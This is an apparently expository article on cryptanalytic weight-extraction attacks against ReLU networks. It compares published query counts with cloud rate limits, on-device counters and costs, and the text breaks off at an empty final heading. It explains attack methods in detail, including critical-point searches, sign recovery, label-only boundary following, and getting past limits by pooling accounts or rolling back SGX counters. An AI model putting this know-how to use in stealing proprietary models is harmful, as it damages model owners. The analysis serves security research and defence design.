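# Weight-extraction query counts compared with practical rate limits

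## What does a query count measure, and what does a rate limit cap?

Model extraction means reconstructing or copying a machine-learning model that one can use but cannot look inside. The attacker sends the model chosen inputs and works backwards from its answers. Training a model takes money, data and skilled labour, so companies often sell a model's answers but keep its weights (the numbers that training produced) to themselves.

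Researchers who develop weight-extraction attacks publish a query count, Q, which is the total number of queries an attack uses. One query is one input together with the answer it returns. Companies that run models set rate limits, which cap the queries that one account, key or device may make per unit of time, mainly to prevent abuse and share out computing capacity. Dividing Q by the rate limit gives the length of an attack, but the result is meaningful only once it is clear what each number counts.

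### The network and the attacker

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights A and adds a vector of biases b, giving Ax + b. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to every entry. Extraction papers focus on ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. One row of weights, with its bias and its ReLU, is a neuron. The shorthand 784-128-1 describes a network that takes 784 numbers (the pixels of a 28-by-28 image), passes them through 128 neurons and returns one number. Even this small network has about 100,000 weights.

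An attacker can exploit ReLU because it makes the network piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If the whole network were linear, with 784 inputs, it would have 785 unknowns, and 785 well-chosen queries would determine them. With ReLUs, the attacker first has to find critical points, the inputs at which one neuron switches. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, find them by binary search along random lines, looking for places where the slope changes. The size of the change in each input direction then gives that neuron's weights up to a common factor. Once they have recovered the first layer, they remove its effect and start on the next. Q is the total number of queries used in all these steps.

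Carlini and colleagues treat the problem as similar to code-breaking and judge an attack by the number of chosen inputs and the amount of computation it needs. A rate limit restricts only the inputs. An attacker can sometimes replace queries with computation. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) does this for the step that decides whether a recovered weight vector points the right way or the opposite way. The earlier method followed the border between two labels and needed new queries at every bend. The newer method compares angles between vectors offline, which takes no extra queries, and the attacker has usually collected those vectors already. Q therefore depends on the attack as well as the network, and a better attack can lower it.

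Published counts also assume conditions that favor the attacker, who knows the architecture, can send any real-valued input, and faces a model that computes in high precision. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, have since dropped the first assumption in practical attacks on ReLU networks by guessing each layer's width and watching for signs of a wrong guess. The other two still matter because an interface that accepts only 8-bit images and returns rounded scores does not satisfy them.

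### Scores or labels

With score access, also called the soft-label setting, the attacker sees the model's numerical outputs, either probabilities or the raw scores they are computed from (logits). With label-only access, also called the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the top-scoring class, such as "dog" or "cat".

A label from a ten-class model carries at most log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, while a single 64-bit score can carry up to 64. However many labels an attacker collects, they can reveal at most where the borders between classes run. Ito and colleagues point out that adding the same affine function (a linear function plus a constant) to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, leaves every label unchanged.

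### What the attacker wants

Nobody can recover the exact original weights of a ReLU network from its outputs, as *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's behavior unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons in a layer. Weight recovery therefore means finding the parameters up to changes of this kind.

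A network recovered in this sense agrees with the original on every input, apart from numerical error. Carlini and colleagues put a number on that error. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest difference in output that still counts as agreement, and δ is the share of inputs for which the difference may exceed ε. Setting δ to zero requires agreement within ε everywhere in S. In their experiments, S is the whole input space, with every entry between 0 and 1, and they report the largest error in any single weight separately.

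The label-only version of the definition needs just one parameter, because two labels either match or differ and there is no size of difference to bound. Ito and colleagues require the two models to return the same label with probability at least 1 − ε under a stated distribution of inputs. (Their ε corresponds to δ above.) Their attack exceeded 98% agreement on 100,000 inputs of random Gaussian noise. The target networks were trained on pictures of digits and clothing, however, and agreement on noise does not guarantee the same agreement on pictures.

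Many attackers want less than an exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues use "fidelity" for agreement with the original on some chosen distribution, such as ordinary photographs, and "task accuracy" for how often the copy gets the right answer, whether or not the original did. The two differ whenever the original makes mistakes: if it mislabels 10 images in 100, a copy that labels all 100 correctly agrees with it on only 90. The usual route to either goal is distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers. The new model copies the original's behaviour but need not share any of its weights, or even its architecture. Some writers use "model extraction" to mean only distillation. *Model Extraction*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, describes an attacker who gathers thousands of input-output pairs from a language model and trains a copycat on them. It classes the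 attack as relatively easy where there are no access controls or query limits.

### Why the counts do not share a scale

Suppose one attack trains a decent copy with ten thousand queries and another recovers every weight with a million. The two attacks achieve different results, so the first is not a hundred times better, and more queries might never have allowed it to recover the weights. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) recounts an experiment in which the adversary had all the training data and settings, but the best copy still reached only 93.4% fidelity because training is partly random.

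Even for one goal, a query count means little without the level of success it achieved. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines a (t, q) attack as one that reaches fidelity t within q queries. Papers with the same target t can still differ in how precise the answers are, what other data the attacker holds, which architecture the copy uses and how the attacker picks inputs. For these reasons, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit model explanations, does not rank extraction methods across papers. It recommends comparing query counts at a fixed fidelity, which seems right, though few published numbers allow it.

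No query count holds for every network. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k whose output is zero except on a fraction of about p^−k of the input space, where p is the number of values each input can take. In the worst case, the attacker has to find that part by trial and error. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 10, a network only 30 neurons wide needs on the order of 2^80 queries. This case is contrived, and trained networks have proved far easier to extract. But the published counts are measurements on particular networks, and another network could need more or fewer queries.

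### Who counts the queries

In a cloud API, the model runs on the provider's servers and customers send requests over the internet. The provider counts usage itself, so an attacker cannot tamper with the count. It counts by account, not by person. OpenAI's *Rate limits* applies caps to organizations and projects, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* applies them to organizations. These caps do not show how many organizations or projects one attacker can control.

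If the provider ships the model file to the user's own device, there is nothing to count, since the user holds the weights. One remedy is to run the whole model inside secure hardware, a protected part of the processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read. In *MLCapsule*, Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) built such a system on Intel's SGX. After the hardware proves to the provider that it is running the expected code, the provider sends the weights in encrypted form. The device can then work offline, and the secure hardware does the counting. Before each classification, it checks a stored counter against a threshold fixed at installation and returns an error if the counter has passed it.

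The device's owner can roll back the counter. SGX encrypts its saved state but leaves the file with the owner, who can replace it with an older copy that has a lower count. Hanzlik and colleagues point to hardware counters and distributed software schemes that block this rollback. They also describe a variant in which the provider must sign a hash (a short fingerprint) of every input. This lets the provider do the counting but rules out offline use. They also acknowledge that a published attack had already broken the SGX generation they used.

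Secure hardware has little memory and runs slowly, so other designs split the model and keep only some layers inside. *TensorShield* (2025) describes how an attacker can read an unprotected model's weights by dumping the device's memory, and the same attack works on any weights a split design leaves in ordinary memory. Only code inside the secure hardware can keep a trustworthy query count, and it can count only calls to the shielded layers. The device's owner controls everything around those layers and may be able to feed them inputs that no run of the whole model would produce. One "query" then means one input to a shielded layer and the output it returns, and extracting a single layer this way can take far fewer queries than extracting a full network. HybridTEE, one of the systems reviewed in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), places part of the model in remote secure hardware,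 so a server takes part in the computation and could keep its own count.

All of this assumes that the protection works. *MirageNet* (2026) treats black-box querying as the attacker's remaining option once a model is protected, but it also describes a way around some protections. If a design only scrambles weights that started from a public model, an attacker can match the scrambled weights to the public ones by similarity and undo the scrambling with simple linear transformations, without adding to the query count.

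### Bursts, sustained rates and lifetime quotas

Many services enforce limits with a token bucket. The bucket holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Each request takes one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. Amazon Web Services calls B the burst and r the steady-state rate in *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway*. Over t seconds, a client can make at most B + rt requests. With a burst of 100 and a rate of one a second, a client can make 86,500 requests in a day, of which the burst supplies 100. Burst limits protect servers from spikes, but they have little effect on the total number of queries in an attack that runs for days, which depends mainly on r.

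Daily and monthly quotas are also sustained limits. A quota in AWS's *QuotaSettings* resets every day, week or month, so 10,000 queries a month averages one about every four and a half minutes, indefinitely. A monthly spending cap works the same way, and the number of queries it allows is the cap divided by the price per query. Where several caps apply, the tightest one determines r. For example, one of Anthropic's published settings for its Claude Fable 5 models allows 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens (fragments of text) a minute, so queries that average more than 125 tokens hit the token cap first.

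A lifetime quota never refills. The threshold in MLCapsule is one: when the count runs out, it stays out unless the provider issues more.

A rate limit is not always a firm cap. AWS applies its usage-plan throttles and quotas on a best-effort basis and warns customers not to rely on them to block access. On a device, hardware speed can cap queries even when no one has set a limit. In tests by Hanzlik and colleagues, the image classifier VGG-16 took 1.145 seconds per input inside SGX, which allows about 75,000 queries a day.

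### From counts to time

For a sustained rate limit, the length of an attack is

time = Q / (rate × number of accounts or devices).

At one query a second from one account, this gives:

| Query count | Queries | Time at one query a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 2^20 | about 1.05 million | 12 days |
| 2^30 | about 1.07 billion | 34 years |
| 2^40 | about 1.1 trillion | 34,800 years |

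Each row is 1,024 times the one above, so an attacker with a thousand times the throughput, from a higher rate limit or more accounts, moves up about one row.

The formula assumes that the work divides evenly. The steps of a single binary search cannot be split up, because each depends on the previous answer, but an attack runs many searches and can spread them across accounts. Pooling devices also requires that they all hold the same weights. If each device has a lifetime quota of L queries, the attacker needs at least Q / L devices, however long they wait. With L at one million, an attack of 2^30 queries needs at least 1,074 devices.

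### Feasibility or cost

A rate limit makes weight extraction infeasible if the attack would take longer than the model's useful life, even with the largest budget the attacker could plausibly have for accounts, devices and fees. Otherwise, the limit affects only the cost. A model's useful life ends when its weights are no longer worth stealing, for instance because a better model has replaced it.

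This example assumes, for illustration, that a model has a useful life of two years and that each account is limited to one query per second. One account can complete a 2^20-query attack with most of the two years to spare. A 2^30-query attack needs about 17 accounts, which is a minor obstacle. A 2^40-query attack needs about 17,400, and whether that is practical depends on who is attacking and how hard accounts are to get.

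An attacker can run out of money before running out of time. Hanzlik and colleagues quote a 2018 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's vision API. At that price, 2^20 queries cost about $1,600, 2^30 cost about $1.6 million and 2^40 cost about $1.6 billion. A large company could afford 2^30 queries but a hobbyist could not, so the same limit can be enough to stop one attacker but not another.

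A rate limit can slow an attack and still fail to protect the model. Lowering the limit from one query per second to one every ten seconds lengthens the 2^20-query attack from twelve days to four months on one account, but the attacker still has about twenty months in which the extracted weights are useful. With ten accounts, the attack takes twelve days again.

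## How many queries does full weight recovery need when the model returns scores?

The 2^20 queries in that example are about right for a small network that returns scores. Published counts for full weight recovery with score access range from 2^16 queries, for a network with 210 weights, to almost 2^30, for one with eight hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The second network has about 120 times as many weights as the first, but extracting it took about 14,000 times as many queries, mostly because it is deeper.

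### Where the queries go

In the layer-by-layer attack by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker can use queries to find critical points, recover weights from them, determine each neuron's sign and correct numerical errors.

Finding a critical point by plain binary search takes about one query for each bit of precision. Carlini and colleagues use fewer, because the network's output is a straight line on either side of the critical point. The attacker measures the value and slope at both ends of an interval, calculates where the two lines would cross and sends one query there. If the output there matches the predicted value, the interval almost certainly contains a single critical point, and the attacker has located it precisely with about five queries. If not, the attacker splits the interval and tries again.

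Reading the weights takes more work. Suppose x is a critical point of a first-layer neuron whose weights form the vector a. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, describe the measurement as a second difference. For a small step ε in a direction Δ,

f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x) = ε × c × |a · Δ|,

where c depends on how strongly the neuron affects the output. Every other neuron behaves linearly near x, so its contribution cancels. Stepping along input i gives c|a_i|, and dividing by the result for input 1 gives the ratio |a_i / a_1|. To learn whether the two weights have the same sign, the attacker steps along both inputs at once: their contributions add up if the signs match and partly cancel if they differ. Each measurement needs two new queries, since f(x) is already known, so reading a whole row costs about four queries per weight.

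At this stage the attacker does not know which neuron, or even which layer, a critical point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues collect many critical points, take a reading at each and keep the weight vectors that appear more than once. They expected readings from deeper layers to look random and never match. The attacker therefore has to make enough queries for a full reading at every critical point, including duplicates and points from the wrong layer.

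Beyond the first layer, the attacker can no longer change a layer's inputs one at a time, so they make small random changes to the network's input, use the layers they have already recovered to calculate what reaches the target layer, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights. At any input, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off, and the weights attached to them have no effect on the output. Each critical point therefore reveals only part of a row, and the attacker has to combine several to recover the whole row. If some entries are still missing, the attacker follows the target neuron's boundary as it bends through the input space, until the previous-layer neurons for those entries switch on.

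This gives each neuron's weights up to a common factor, which may be negative. A positive factor is harmless, but a negative one makes the ReLU block values it should pass. If the network narrows enough from layer to layer, the attacker can find inputs that push a single neuron slightly up or down and see which push changes the output. Otherwise, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs in the layer offline, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of neurons in the layer, but the computation doubles with each extra neuron.

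Small errors also grow from layer to layer. In their account, an error of about 10^−6 in the first layer's weights becomes 10^−4 in the second, which can prevent recovery of the third. They therefore refine each layer before moving on, using the recovered weights to predict where further critical points are, searching nearby for the true ones and refitting the weights. This reduces the relative error from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better. The output layer has no ReLU, and Liu and colleagues recover it from answers they have already collected.

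### Counts for shallow networks

The table shows the query counts and errors that Carlini and colleagues report, and ratios calculated from those figures. Their parameter totals leave out biases, so the second column counts only weights.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight | Queries per hidden neuron | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 | 312 | 3,300 | 2^−36 |
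| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 | 206 | 5,700 | 2^−27 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 | 92 | 6,200 | 2^−40 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 | 24 | 18,800 | 2^−30 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | 30 | 23,200 | 2^−29 |

Queries per weight fall steeply as the networks get bigger, mostly because of their shape rather than their size. The two largest networks have only one hidden layer, and more than 99% of their weights are in the first layer, where the attacker controls every input directly and one critical point reveals 784 weights. In the smallest network, a critical point reveals at most ten weights, but the attacker still has to find it, work out which layer it belongs to and refine the result. Queries per neuron rise from top to bottom of the table.

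The increase from 24 to 30 between the last two rows probably comes from repeated readings. Random lines don't pick out particular neurons, so the attacker keeps hitting ones already found while searching for the last few new ones. If every neuron is equally likely to turn up and the attacker needs to see each one twice, they need about 6.0 critical points per neuron with 32 neurons and 7.6 with 128. At four queries per weight for each reading, that comes to 24 and 30 queries per weight. The match is closer than expected for such a rough estimate, which ignores the queries used for searching and refining, but it suggests that repeated readings account for most of the total.

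Rolnick and Körding had published another attack on deep ReLU networks in the same year. Carlini and colleagues report that it needed 2^22 queries for the 210-weight network, 64 times as many as their own attack, and recovered the weights with a maximum error of 2^−12. On a 10-20-20-1 network, it used 2^25 queries and still failed after ten attempts, whereas the newer attack needed 2^17.1 queries.

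An attack that uses fewer queries can recover the weights less accurately. On the 784-32-1 network, an earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 2^18.2 queries, half as many as the attack by Carlini and colleagues in the table. But it left an error of up to 2^−1.7, or about 0.3, in a single weight, and the copy's output could differ from the original's by more than 20. The attack by Carlini and colleagues kept that difference to within about 2^−27.

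None of these networks has more than three hidden layers, and the one with three has layers of only 20, 10 and 10 neurons. When a network does not narrow enough, the search over signs limits the attack. A layer of 256 neurons would require searching 2^256 combinations, which is infeasible even without a rate limit.

### Recovering the signs of a large network

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues replaced that search with three methods whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size. They tested the methods on a network that sorts colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The network has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and takes 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value in a 32-by-32 image.

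For the first two layers, the attacker solves a single system of linear equations whose unknowns are the effects of the layer's neurons on the output near a chosen input. An inactive neuron has no effect, so a zero in the solution identifies it as inactive, which determines the sign of its weights. A layer of width d takes d + 1 queries, or 257 for the 256-neuron layers of the CIFAR-10 network. This works only if the attacker can vary the layer's inputs in at least d independent directions. For the second layer, the attacker can usually choose an input that activates every first-layer neuron, but they lose that control in deeper layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, random inputs left an average of only about 70 independent directions after the third layer.

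The middle layers need a statistical test that the researchers call the neuron wiggle. Starting from a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker nudges the input in the direction that changes this neuron most, and then in the opposite direction. The neuron's ReLU passes the change on one side and blocks it on the other, so the side with the larger change in output is probably the one where the neuron is active. Other neurons change too and can mislead the test, so the attacker repeats it at s critical points and goes with the majority. Each test uses three queries, one at the critical point and one on either side, which gives

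queries for a layer's signs = 3 × s × width.

With s = 200 and a width of 256, that is 153,600 queries a layer. In their introduction, Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe using the wiggle on six of the eight layers, which would take 921,600 queries. In the detailed results they use it on five, which takes 768,000. The last hidden layer has its own method, which needs fewer queries: 4 × width + 1, or 1,025. By these formulas, recovering the signs of the whole network takes somewhat under a million queries.

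Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered only the 2,048 missing signs, one for each hidden neuron. They assumed that the attacker already knew every neuron's weights up to a common factor. Their query count, which is less than one per parameter for a network of about 1.25 million parameters, therefore does not cover full extraction.

3 × s × width underestimates the number of queries needed even for the signs alone. The formula assumes that the attacker already has s critical points for each neuron, and some neurons rarely switch. When Liu and colleagues ran the wiggle on the same network, they capped the search at a million critical points because collecting 200 for some neurons would have taken too many queries. With that cap, the wiggle got 15 signs wrong. Computers also work with finite precision, so the attacker has to take larger steps than the theory assumes and use extra queries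 to check that no other neuron has switched.

### Why the attack stopped at the third layer

Canales-Martínez and colleagues took the weights as given, but nobody had yet shown that an attacker could obtain them. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster and colleagues ran both steps and found that the main bottleneck was now the earlier one, recovering the ratios between weights, rather than finding the signs. Liu and colleagues recount that one target was a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Even with perfect knowledge of the preceding layers, 36 hours of running recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth hidden layer and none in the eighth.

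Foerster and colleagues also found that, in many networks, testing more critical points did not make the wiggle's doubtful signs any more certain. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected the extra tests to correct those signs. For the neurons still in doubt, Foerster and colleagues went back to trying every combination of signs.

Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty with the ratios to two faults in the original method. The first is that it can leave the attacker with too few equations to solve for the weights. Suppose two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second near some input. Any small change to the input has to pass through the two active neurons in the first layer, so it can reach the third layer in only two independent directions. The attacker then has two equations for three unknown weights. The deeper the target layer, the more likely some earlier layer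 has too few active neurons. In a digit network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer gave equations with a single solution.

Each remaining point still narrows the possible weights to a small family. Liu and colleagues calculate where two such families from the same neuron intersect, which makes at least 90% of the critical points usable. This calculation runs offline, so it saves queries that the attacker would otherwise use to look for better points.

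The other fault was assuming that critical points from deeper layers would never agree. They can agree if the same neurons are active at both points in all the layers in between. The attacker may then mistake a deeper neuron for one in the target layer. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues calculate 100 places where each neuron's boundary should cross the boundaries of neurons they have already recovered, and query the real network to check that the boundary is still there. If it has bent away before one of those places, it must have crossed the boundary of a neuron they have not recovered yet, so the point belongs to a deeper layer. This check catches many of the wrong points, and they remove most of the rest by looking at how often each candidate turned up and how many of its weights are missing.

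They also combined the wiggle with the system of equations, using the wiggle only for neurons where it gives a clear answer and solving the equations for the signs of the others. On the CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons per layer, this recovered every sign, although they again supplied the preceding weights.

### End-to-end extraction of eight-layer networks

Liu and colleagues then ran the complete attack, using what they had actually recovered of the earlier layers to attack each new one. Two of the three runs finished. The totals below combine their separate query counts for ratios and signs.

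| Network | Weights | Queries for ratios | Queries for signs | Total queries | Queries per weight | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 784 inputs, eight layers of 8 | 6,728 | 2^27.4 | 2^26.8 | 2^28.1 | 44,000 | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 inputs, eight layers of 8 | 25,104 | 2^29.4 | 2^27.7 | 2^29.8 | 37,000 | 73.5% |
| Digits, 784 inputs, eight layers of 16 | 14,352 | 2^27.8 | 2^28.4 | 2^29.1 | not applicable | stopped at layer 7 |

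The CIFAR-10 network here has almost exactly as many weights as the 784-32-1 network that Carlini and colleagues extracted with 2^19.2 queries. Recovering it took about 930 million queries, about 1,550 times as many, and gave a less complete copy. The networks also differ in input size, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still shows that a figure like "30 queries per parameter" is a poor guide to how many queries a deeper network needs.

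The size of the network's input explains part of the query count. Liu and colleagues collect 3,000 critical points for every layer after the first. In the second layer, recovering the ratios averages about 6,500 queries per critical point for the smaller digit network and 25,000 for the CIFAR-10 network. Both figures are close to eight queries per input of the whole network, even though the second layer itself has only eight inputs. A likely reason is that the check for deeper neurons requires the direction of each neuron's boundary in the original input space, which has as many components as the picture has values. Finding the ratios of the 64 weights in the CIFAR-10 network's second layer took more than a million queries per weight.

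Recovering the signs also took many queries. For a layer of eight neurons, 3 × s × width with s = 200 gives 4,800 queries, but Liu and colleagues used about 20 million in the third layer of the smaller digit network. The formula leaves out the queries needed to find suitable points, and the difference gives a rough idea of how many those are.

Coverage, in the last column, is the share of inputs on which no missing weight affects the output. Liu and colleagues measure it over a large box of possible inputs, not over photographs or digits. Both completed runs recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that can influence the output, yet coverage was only about 74%. The percentage of weights makes the recovery look more complete than it is, because nearly all the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. A single missing weight in a deeper layer can affect the output on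 a large share of inputs. For example, one in the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network affects 23% of them.

On about three quarters of the inputs, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.003% for the smaller digit network and 0.036% for the CIFAR-10 network. On the rest, the error rose sharply.

More queries would recover only some of the missing weights. Liu and colleagues distinguish weights that the attacker could find with a longer search from weights that their methods cannot reach. The attacker takes readings only at critical points, so a weight is unreachable if the neuron it comes from is off at every critical point of the neuron it feeds. In a separate test with all the preceding layers supplied, they doubled the number of critical points from 3,000 to 6,000. Coverage rose from 71.4% to 79.5% for the digit network with 16 neurons per layer, but only from 74.1%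 to 74.8% for the one with 8 neurons per layer, which has several unreachable weights.

The end-to-end run by Liu and colleagues on the 16-neuron network failed at the seventh layer after about 590 million queries. They recovered only 12 of that layer's 16 neurons, and those imprecisely. They also report a total of 2^28.5 queries for this network, but they got that figure by attacking each layer separately with the earlier layers already correct, so it does not measure a complete extraction.

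They name floating-point error as the main remaining obstacle to deeper end-to-end attacks. Computation is a further problem for wide networks. Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 critical points for the fourth layer of a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons. They could easily filter out wrong points, since accidental agreement is rare in wide layers. But they ran out of hardware when comparing the points with one another, because that work grows at least with the square of the number of points. If each critical point takes about eight queries per input here as well, this one layer would need over 600 million queries.

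None of these attacks has a published end-to-end query count for a network that is both deep and wide. The largest network discussed has 1.25 million parameters, and only sign recovery has a measured result for it.

### What the attacker has to be given

All of these counts apply to fully connected ReLU networks. As set out earlier, they assume the attacker can choose any input and receives unprocessed 64-bit scores. Except in the work of Shen and colleagues, they also assume the attacker knows the architecture.

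The architecture matters because the attacker recovers many groups of matching weight vectors and has to know how many to keep. Shen and colleagues start by guessing one neuron and increase the guess step by step. If the guess for a layer is too high, the weight vectors they recover for the next layer end in zeros, one for each excess neuron. For networks that narrow, the sign test can also indicate that the guess is too low, because both pushes then change the output, whereas only one does at the correct width.

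For the first clue, the attacker can reuse the readings at critical points because they do not depend on the guess at the architecture, so repeating the attack for each guess probably does not multiply the number of queries. The second clue needs new inputs for each guess, but only a few per neuron. Hiding the architecture therefore looks like a weak defence for the kinds of network these attacks can already handle.

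The activation function is a more serious restriction. Carlini and colleagues call ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack, though any function made of straight pieces would work. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their method extends to variants such as leaky ReLU, which has a small slope in place of zero for negative inputs, but not to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with no sharp corner for the attacker to find. Extraction could in principle work on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, because each filter is equivalent to an ordinary layer with many repeated weights. The researchers leave transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as an open problem, along with models that take text, where an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount.

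Many deployed systems also return less precise scores than the attack assumes. If a service rounds its scores to four decimal places, rounding can shift the second difference by up to 0.0002, because the second difference combines three answers and counts one of them twice. If the attacker takes a step of 0.001 and the weight times the neuron's effect on the output is 0.05, the signal is only 0.00005. A longer step would increase the signal but make it more likely that another neuron switches along the way. Returning probabilities instead of raw scores hinders the attacker much less because, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out, the bends remain visible.

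Restrictions on inputs have a similar effect. An image service that accepts 8-bit pixels allows brightness to change only in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can rarely land on a critical point and cannot take the tiny steps around it that the measurement requires. Liu and colleagues search a box that extends 1,000 units from zero in every direction, far outside the range of normal pixel values. If a service rejects such inputs, the attacker has fewer critical points to find, but also fewer weights to recover. A neuron that stays on or stays off for all valid inputs acts as a fixed part of the network, so the attacker does not need its individual weights.

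A provider could go further and add noise to the scores, or withhold them and return only a label. Carlini and colleagues expect either measure to defeat their attack. Noise makes the second difference unreliable, and a label alone gives the attacker no slope to measure.

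## How many queries does full weight recovery need when the model returns only a label?

An attacker can still recover the weights when the model returns only a label, but needs far more queries. Ito and colleagues report what they believe is the first complete extraction of deep, trained networks from labels alone. They used about 5.3 billion queries (2^32.3) on a network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion (2^36.6) on one with six, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. In the closest test with scores, Liu and colleagues recovered six layers of the same width before failing at the seventh, after about 590 million queries. The label-only attack on six layers used about 180 times as many.

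### How labels reveal a neuron

An attacker who sees scores can tell that a neuron has switched because the slope of the output changes. An attacker who sees only labels can miss the switch, because if it happens inside the region that the model labels "dog", the label is "dog" on both sides. The label changes only at a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score, and they can tie without any neuron switching.

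*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses the shape of the decision boundary instead. The boundary is flat where no neuron switches, because the network is linear there, and it usually bends where a neuron does switch. With three inputs, the boundary looks like a folded sheet of paper. Each fold is an intersection space, where a neuron's switching boundary meets the decision boundary.

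To find a point where the decision boundary bends, the attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels and queries the midpoint between them. The answer shows which half contains the boundary, and the attacker repeats the process on that half. Each answer supplies only one bit, so locating the boundary to the precision of a 64-bit number takes about 50 queries. The attacker finds a second boundary point nearby in the same way, then follows the boundary in a straight line until the boundary bends.

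The next step is to measure which way the boundary faces on each side of the fold. That direction is a vector v, perpendicular to the boundary, with one entry for each input of the network. The attacker steps off the boundary by a small amount α along input 1, then searches for the distance β_i along input i that leads back to it. Because the boundary is flat here,

α × v_1 + β_i × v_i = 0,

so v_i is proportional to 1/β_i. Every β_i needs its own search by halving. With 784 inputs, two sides and about 50 queries per search, measuring both directions takes about 78,000 queries. An attacker with scores needs only two new queries to measure the size of one weight at a critical point.

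In the first layer, a neuron's switching boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to its weight vector. Many planes pass through a single fold, but two different folds on the same plane determine it, which gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The attacker doesn't know which folds belong together, so they have to collect many and test which ones could lie on one plane. For deeper layers, they calculate the target layer's inputs, as they do when the model returns scores. The neuron's switching boundary is flat in terms of those inputs, but they may need more than two folds to cover all its weights.

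Rounding the scores doesn't defend against this method, because the attacker uses only labels. Coarse inputs do hinder the attacker, because with 8-bit pixels a binary search along one input can halve its range only eight times, which is far too few to measure a direction accurately.

### The first label-only attacks

Researchers who worked on score-based extraction had described returning only labels as a defence. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that it was not a complete one. A network with n neurons has up to 2^n patterns of active and inactive neurons, and within each pattern it computes one linear function. They found that n + 1 particular patterns are enough to reveal all the parameters. Their estimate of the number of queries grows in proportion to

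d × 2^n × log2(1/ε),

where d is the number of inputs and ε is the precision the attacker wants. The computation grows as n × 2^(n² + n + k), where k is the number of hidden layers.

By both formulas, the attack is practical only on tiny networks. With four neurons in one hidden layer, the second formula gives about 8 million steps, but with eight neurons it gives about 2^76. For 64 neurons and 784 inputs, the size of the four-layer network that Ito and colleagues later extracted, the first formula gives about 2^79 queries at 40 bits of precision. Carlini and colleagues say the attack needs only a polynomial number of queries, but the first formula is exponential, because its factor 2^n doubles with every added neuron. They also note that the attack's experiments covered at most four neurons. Chen and colleagues report extracting networks with about 100,000 parameters, but with so few neurons,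 nearly all of those parameters must be first-layer weights attached to a very large input. The attack also works only on models with a single output, which choose between two classes.

Following the boundary to its folds removed these limits in theory. Carlini and colleagues reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and 832 hidden neurons, and argued that queries and computation grow only polynomially with network size.

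However, their experiments on trained networks used white-box access, the ability to look inside the model, which a real attacker would not have. Ito and colleagues explain that the sign-recovery test calculated the boundary's direction from the weights and detected switching neurons from the network's internal state. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, add that the experiment left out the time needed to sort the folds by neuron, which would have meant comparing about a million folds with one another.

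From outside, measuring the boundary on both sides of one fold takes 2 × 3,072 searches, or about 300,000 queries at 50 per search. Doing this for the million folds would take about 300 billion queries, or about 2^38, not counting the queries needed to follow the boundary or recover signs. This is a rough estimate, and nobody has run such an attack to completion.

Carlini and colleagues later added a complete black-box demonstration on a smaller network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues caution that this network had never been trained on data. Its designers made the weight vectors in each hidden layer perpendicular to one another and adjusted the biases so that each neuron was active about half the time. The sign test gives a clear answer at inputs where every earlier neuron is active. Such inputs are rare in trained networks, but this design makes them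 much easier to find.

### Recovering signs without new queries

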